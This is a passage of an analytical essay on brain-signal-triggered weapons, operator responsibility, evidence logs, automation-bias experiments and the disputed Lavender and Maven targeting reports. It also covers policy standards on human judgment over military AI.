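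Angela Smith's theory doesn't require this kind of control. She argues that people can be responsible for attitudes they never chose, because those attitudes reflect what they value. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't decide to forget, but the friend can still fairly ask for an explanation. The operator might therefore have to answer for the brain response itself, if it reflected a judgment about the man.

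A strong brain response to a target usually wouldn't reflect a prejudice. The simplest explanation is that the operator was looking for a rifle and saw one. If the operator regularly responded more strongly to men in traditional dress, whatever they were carrying, that might reflect a prejudice, and other people could fairly criticise the operator for it. A single response couldn't show this, because many other things affect its size. Criticising the operator for a prejudice would also be different from blaming them for a death.

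The operator's first reaction killed the man, whereas a rifleman with the same reaction might have lowered the rifle and never mentioned it. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the worry that people who depend on interfaces may end up deserving more blame and punishment than others because of things outside their control. If the operator deserves more blame than the rifleman, it must be for choosing a weapon that can strike on a first reaction.

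An operator's feeling about who fired is unreliable. In one experiment, people reported feeling strongly in control of a virtual hand, although the interface meant to move it didn't work. In another, delaying what people saw weakened their feeling of having caused a movement. The cognitive scientist Pim Haselager has argued that adding intelligent software to an interface can also affect this sense of agency. An operator might feel guilty about a shot caused by noise in the brain signal, or sincerely deny causing one that followed a real brain response.

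### When the brain did not respond

The case is different if the operator's brain responds to the man as it would to any harmless picture, but a clenched jaw or random noise pushes the decoder's score over the threshold. The gun fires as before, and the operator says the same thing afterwards, but this time the operator did nothing to pick out the man. There was no motive to identify with, no process in the operator that responded badly to reasons, and no attitude to criticise. The operator can be responsible only for having connected the gun.

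Software that learns a user's habits could cause the same kind of error. Weinberger and Greenbaum imagine someone with an artificial limb who usually makes movements A, B and C in that order. One day the person wants to do A, B and D, but the software predicts C and the limb hits a bystander. A gun's decoder might learn that an operator often responds to lone men near trees, and the gun might then fire on a weaker brain signal when such a man is in view. The decoder's score would depend partly on how the operator had responded to other people.

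*Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces* (2024) argues that we should treat a brain-computer interface like any other complex tool, so we can judge the user without knowing whether it decoded their intentions correctly. This is persuasive for the operator's decision to connect, since the operator took the same risk whether a real brain response or noise in the signal fired the gun, but less so for the shot itself. Only a real response could tell us anything about the operator's attitudes, and the army needs to know which one fired the gun to decide whether to retrain the operator or repair the decoder.

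### Whether logs could tell the two apart

It can remain unclear whether the person or the interface started a movement, which Bublitz and colleagues call an "epistemic gap". White is more hopeful about evidence, because a brain-triggered weapon would probably record the operator's brain at the moment of the crime. Courts almost never have such a recording of a defendant.

A good log would contain the images, their exact timing, the EEG, the score and the threshold. Investigators could use it to find a loose electrode, a burst of muscle activity or a response that belonged to the previous picture. If the score was below the threshold, they would know that the gun had malfunctioned. An eye tracker could record whether the operator had looked at the man.

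A high decoder score doesn't show that the viewer's brain responded, because noise can also produce one. Calibration doesn't separate the two causes, because its labels describe the pictures, not the viewer's brain responses. When the decoder flags a harmless picture, engineers count a false alarm whether the viewer's brain mistook the picture for a target or noise caused the flag, so a published false alarm rate combines both errors.

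In a hypothetical example, an operator views 1,000 harmless men with rifles, and the operator's brain responds to 100 of them as targets. The decoder detects 90% of those responses. Noise also makes it flag 5% of the other 900.

- Shots after a real response: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Shots caused by noise: 900 × 0.05 = 45

Before anyone examines the log, the odds are two to one that a particular shot followed a real response. If the recording shows a pattern that real responses produce four times as often as noise does, the odds rise to eight to one, a probability of about 89%. That might be enough for a compensation claim, but a one-in-nine chance that the shot followed only noise is a lot of doubt for a criminal trial. In practice, investigators wouldn't know the starting figures, because estimating them would require another way to tell real responses from noise.

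They could show the operator the picture many more times, and the averaged recording might show how the operator's brain tends to react to the man. It wouldn't show how it reacted on the day of the strike. The operator would also know by then that the man was a herder and that he had died, which could change the response.

A court might also have trouble getting the recording. White thinks a defendant could probably refuse to hand over incriminating brain data, because the Rome Statute protects people from having to testify against themselves. But the army would probably hold the recording, and an operator who believed that noise in the signal had fired the gun would want the court to see it.

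The best additional evidence would be a deliberate response from the operator at the time of the shot. If operators also pressed a button for every target they saw, a press that clearly matched the picture of the man would show that the operator had taken him for a target. A missing press would be weaker evidence that the operator had not, because people hesitate and forget. Showing the images more slowly would make the presses easier to match, but an army that did this could use the button instead of the brain signal to fire the gun.

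## Brain-signal confirmation compared with quick approval of algorithmic targets

A button press shows more clearly than a brain signal that a person meant to approve a target, but it doesn't show that the person thought about the target. Someone who approves every target the software proposes can press a button hundreds of times a day without judging anything. If armies already work this way, replacing the button with a brain signal might not make matters worse.

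### The dispute over Lavender

The best-documented case comes from *‘Lavender’*, an article by Abraham (2024) for +972 and Local Call. Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects the army could kill. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it chose someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Abraham also reported that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

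Twenty seconds per target is long compared with an EEG image search, in which a viewer could see 200 pictures in that time. If the source is right, the bigger problem was that the officers checked only whether the target was male. That check can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who happens to share a militant's name. Suppose the system lists 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, 95 of whom are men. At 20 seconds each, an officer who checks only the target's sex will finish the list in about five and a half hours and approve all 95 men listed by mistake.

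The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Its procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

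Some of this is compatible with Abraham's article, because the IDF described its rules and the sources described what officers did. But the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, which contradicts the article. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it couldn't verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

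There is also some doubt about the 20-second figure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important decision was choosing that level, much as choosing the threshold is in an EEG system.

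A longer review might not have helped much either. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who spends an hour checking a name against the same faulty data may still approve the wrong person.

### Targeting speed in the war against Iran

More recent evidence from US forces covers the number of targets and the speed of the whole process more than the time spent on each approval. The Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other data to help staff identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of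 hours or days. Such systems helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period, but there is no known public data on how long commanders spent on each one.

A large number of targets doesn't prove that commanders approved them carelessly. Suppose an army has to approve 1,000 targets in a day. If 20 officers split the work over 12-hour shifts, they can spend more than 14 minutes on each target. A single commander working 12 hours would have 43 seconds for each. The number of people available to check targets therefore matters as much as the speed of the software, and Maven is appealing partly because it needs so few people.

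### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested automation bias in a simulated drone war. Participants watched eight pictures of possible targets, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

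The participants didn't know the advice was random, but the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The researchers had also reminded them that errors could kill children.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
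| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants' final answers were less accurate than chance when the robot had contradicted them. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification 67.9% of the time when an expressive humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box. They showed some caution, since they were less likely to change an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies".

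Trained analysts might behave differently. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people unsure, not to copy a real military procedure, and participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. They could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed was gone. Extra time helps little without the relevant information, and an officer with a name and a photograph but no intelligence file is in much the same position.

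In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. The picture usually contained enough information to answer correctly. Participants then received advice that was right or wrong at random, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

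People changed their answers 23% of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI seems to make people more trusting of the algorithm than minimal familiarity does.

Changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias, though. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than guessing. Anyone that unsure has good reason to take advice from an extensively tested system.

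Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore looked separately at cases in which the AI was wrong. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, while the comparison group had an 18.2% chance. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the comparison group in 2022, so other differences could have contributed.

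To catch one of the machine's mistakes, a person has to identify the aircraft correctly and then stick to that answer, so the 8.3% doesn't mean that cadets would catch more than nine in ten. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often cadets would do both.

| When the AI is wrong | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer is right | 77% | 52% |
| Person then switches to the AI's wrong answer | 8% | 18% |
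| Person keeps the right answer and catches the mistake | 69% | 34% |

On these figures, cadets would miss 31 of every 100 machine errors, eight because they deferred to the AI and 23 because they had made the same mistake themselves. Teaching officers to resist a machine's advice would help only with the eight. The real results could be worse, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials they list is about what they would get by counting all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

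The chance to refuse a machine's suggestion is valuable only if people can tell when to use it, because both rejecting good advice and trusting bad advice can be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total and were partly caused by errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification.

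More accurate software would make fewer mistakes overall, but officers might catch a smaller share of them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### Comparing the two practices

The table compares quick approval by button with an imagined system in which a brain response counts as approval of a target that software proposed. The sonar mine search used brain responses in a similar way, but only to label pictures.

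| | Brain response as approval | Quick approval by button |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | A fraction of a second per picture | About 20 seconds per target in the disputed Lavender account |
| Information seen | A small picture | Whatever the officer opens, which may be very little |
| Ability to refuse | None for a particular picture, except by looking away | Yes, though orders or time pressure may discourage it |
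| Ability to give reasons | The viewer can describe the picture but can't know what produced the score | The officer can explain the decision, if there was a reason for it |
| Independence from the machine's suggestion | Fairly high if the viewer sees no recommendation | Low if the recommendation comes first |
| Record left | Picture, EEG, score and threshold | Decision, time spent and files opened |

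The best argument for the brain signal is its independence. In the mine search, only about 4% of the pictures contained a mine, so viewers had little reason to expect one in the next picture, whereas an officer who knows that targeting software is right nine times out of ten can reasonably assume the next target is real.

The decoder would also reject some of the software's proposals. In the Army's desert-town experiment, it passed over about 61% of unarmed people, while an officer who approved everything would have passed over none. A decoder could therefore prevent some deaths that a careless officer would allow, even if the brain response isn't a judgment.

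But this works only if the mistake is visible. A viewer may notice that a supposed tank is a lorry. A photograph usually doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so a brain response couldn't correct a list like the one Abraham describes. The officer with 20 seconds could at least open the intelligence file, or refuse to approve the target without it.

The army would also have to pad the list with empty pictures, as in the mine search, because most proposals will be real targets if the software works well. If 900 of 1,000 proposals were real, the army would need 22,500 pictures to bring their share down to 4%. Showing them at ten a second would take about 38 minutes, still much less than five and a half hours.

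An army could also get much of this independence with a button. Officers could record their own answer before seeing the software's recommendation, as participants did in the aircraft experiments, and the army could mix in pictures of things that aren't targets. Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first but then changed their minds, so the system would have to keep the first answer and send the case to someone else if the officer changed it after seeing the recommendation.

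A viewer's brain response may not be independent of the software's recommendation either. If viewers knew that the software was confident about a picture, they might pay more attention to it, which could strengthen the response. They might also be less surprised to see a target, which could weaken it. No known study has tested how recommendations affect flags based on brain signals.

If software is wrong 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 0.5% chance that 50 target proposals in a row are all correct (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). An officer who approves 50 in a row has almost certainly approved at least one mistake, and a commander can see this from the approval log without knowing what the officer was thinking. An EEG log is harder to interpret, because random noise also produces a mixture of approvals and rejections, which can look like careful work.

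An officer asked about a strike might admit, "I approved him because he was on the list." That is a bad reason, but the commander can learn from it what has to change. A viewer whose brain response was taken as approval of the same strike could say only what the picture looked like.

### What official standards require

The most relevant wording is in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 edition requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase, and "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation.

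The directive also leaves unclear whether a gun that fires on a brain response is autonomous, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator input. If the brain response counts as input, the gun may not be autonomous and could avoid the extra review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need. If the response doesn't count, because the operator never chose to give it, the gun is autonomous even though it can't fire without the operator's brain response.

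Quick approval fits the directive more easily, because pressing a button is plainly operator input. The requirement also concerns what the design allows people to do. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target may have been free to spend longer, so the design could comply even if the officer's check was worthless. A gun that fired on a brain response without delay would give the operator no chance to take longer before a particular shot. Its makers would have to argue that the operator exercised enough judgment by deciding when to switch it on.

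A rule about weapons might not cover a system like Lavender. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) treats it as a decision-support system, which gives people information or advice but doesn't carry out attacks itself.

Governments have also discussed automation bias in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A provisional text from May 2025, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, includes a directive to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The directive addresses the problem with quick approval. A state might present brain-signal confirmation as one of these measures, since the viewer could respond without seeing the machine's recommendation. Later drafts of the text may differ.

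A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closer to describing judgment. It urges states to train people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments on the use of those systems". A brain response to a briefly shown picture can't take much context into account. But the declaration refers to judgments about using the system, so a state could argue that an operator met the standard by considering where to switch on the gun.

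The newest statements come from the United States and China, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

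"Involved" is a very weak requirement. An officer who approves every target is involved, and so is an operator whose brain response fires a gun. The word "major" weakens the requirement further, because a single shot from a robot vehicle is unlikely to count as a major military operation.

China's wording is stronger. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported the phrase in its title from the two leaders' talks in September, and *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that China used it again in its account of the November meeting. A gun is hard to describe as under human control if its operator can't stop a particular shot, though China could say that being able to switch the gun off is enough. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Trump rejects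 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Trump rejected such regulation during the same trip, so a detailed international rule also looks unlikely soon.

None of these texts defines judgment precisely enough to exclude a brain signal. A rule requiring a deliberate act for each target would exclude brain signals, but officers could still approve targets without scrutinizing them. A minimum review time would prevent approvals within seconds, but officers could comply by waiting without reviewing the target.

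Governments could instead require armies to mix known mistakes into the list of proposed targets, block any attack on them, and measure how many the approval process catches. An officer who checked only whether targets were male would fail this test. A decoder might pass if the mistakes were lorries that looked like tanks, but it would fail if the only sign of a mistake was in an intelligence file. The rule would also have to guarantee the operator a real chance to refuse, since a decoder could pass the test without offering that.
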